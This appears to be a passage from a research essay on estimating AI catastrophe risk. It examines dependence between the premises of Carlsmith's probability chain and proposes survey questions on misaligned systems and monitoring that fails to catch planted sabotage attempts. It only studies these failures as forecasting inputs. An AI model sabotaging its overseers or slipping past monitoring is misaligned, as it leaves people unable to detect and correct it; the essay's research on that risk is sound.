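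The shorter version does reveal something that the longer one leaves out. In the six-premise chain, the alignment premise has a probability of 40%, conditional on strong incentives to build the systems. In the shorter chain, which doesn't assume strong incentives, it has a probability of 35%. Carlsmith explains that without such incentives, an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Since he gives strong incentives an 80% chance, his probability for the alignment premise without them, y, must satisfy

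0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × y = 0.35, so y = 0.15.

The figure is rough because the others are round numbers, but it means Carlsmith thinks the alignment premise is much more likely with strong incentives (40%) than without them (15%). Multiplying the overall probabilities of the two premises would give 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 instead of the correct 0.32. This is dependence within one person's beliefs, which the correlations across reviewers can't reveal. The calculation fixes only whether the systems are feasible and lets the difficulty of alignment vary, so this isn't residual dependence within an easy or hard world.

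### A question that would measure residual dependence

A survey could measure the residual dependence that forecasters believe in by fixing the world type and asking about the same step twice, once supposing that an earlier step failed and once supposing that it held. The published numbers from Carlsmith's reviewers, the superforecasters and Froolow's respondents cover only the case where the earlier step failed, and none are for a fixed difficulty of alignment.

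For example, forecasters could assume an easy world in which alignment methods that work on weaker AI systems keep working as systems get stronger. The survey would then ask:

- What is the probability that the leading company's most capable system turns out to be misaligned?
- Suppose it is misaligned. What is the probability that the company's monitoring misses most of the sabotage attempts that outside testers plant?
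- Suppose it is aligned. What is the probability that the monitoring misses most of them?

With planted attempts, monitoring can fail whether or not alignment has failed. If the second question were about whether a misaligned system escapes detection, the third would make no sense.

Suppose a forecaster answers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The overall probability that monitoring fails is then 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. The answers imply a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for both failures, about three times the 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.013 that comes from multiplying the two overall probabilities. The difference of 0.027 is the residual covariance, which would be zero if the last two answers were equal.

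The survey could also ask for the overall probability that monitoring fails in the easy world. The three answers above imply 13%, so someone who gave them and then said 30% would have contradicted themselves, and the researchers could ask them to reconsider. The researchers could also repeat the questions with an added condition, such as that the company spent two years testing the system. If the gap between 0.4 and 0.1 then nearly disappeared, haste would be the likely common cause.

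With four failure steps, the survey needs seven probabilities for each world type, or 14 for two world types. Four are the chain-rule probabilities, and three are the overall probabilities of the later steps. Comparing the product of the chain-rule probabilities with the product of the overall probabilities of all four steps shows how much assuming independence would change the forecaster's estimate. The same questions would work for Greenblatt's plans.

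Forecasters who see both versions of the monitoring question may give different numbers just because the wording suggests they should. Researchers could avoid this by giving each forecaster only one version, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' averages. That requires more forecasters and shows only the average difference, which could hide the fact that some forecasters believe in positive dependence and others in negative dependence.

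Even a well-designed survey would measure what forecasters believe, not how often safeguards fail together. If forecasters update too little when they suppose that a step has failed, their answers to the two versions of the question will be too similar. Equal answers would therefore be weak evidence of independence. But a forecaster who gives 0.4 to one version and 0.1 to the other is treating the steps as dependent, and so has no reason to multiply their overall probabilities.
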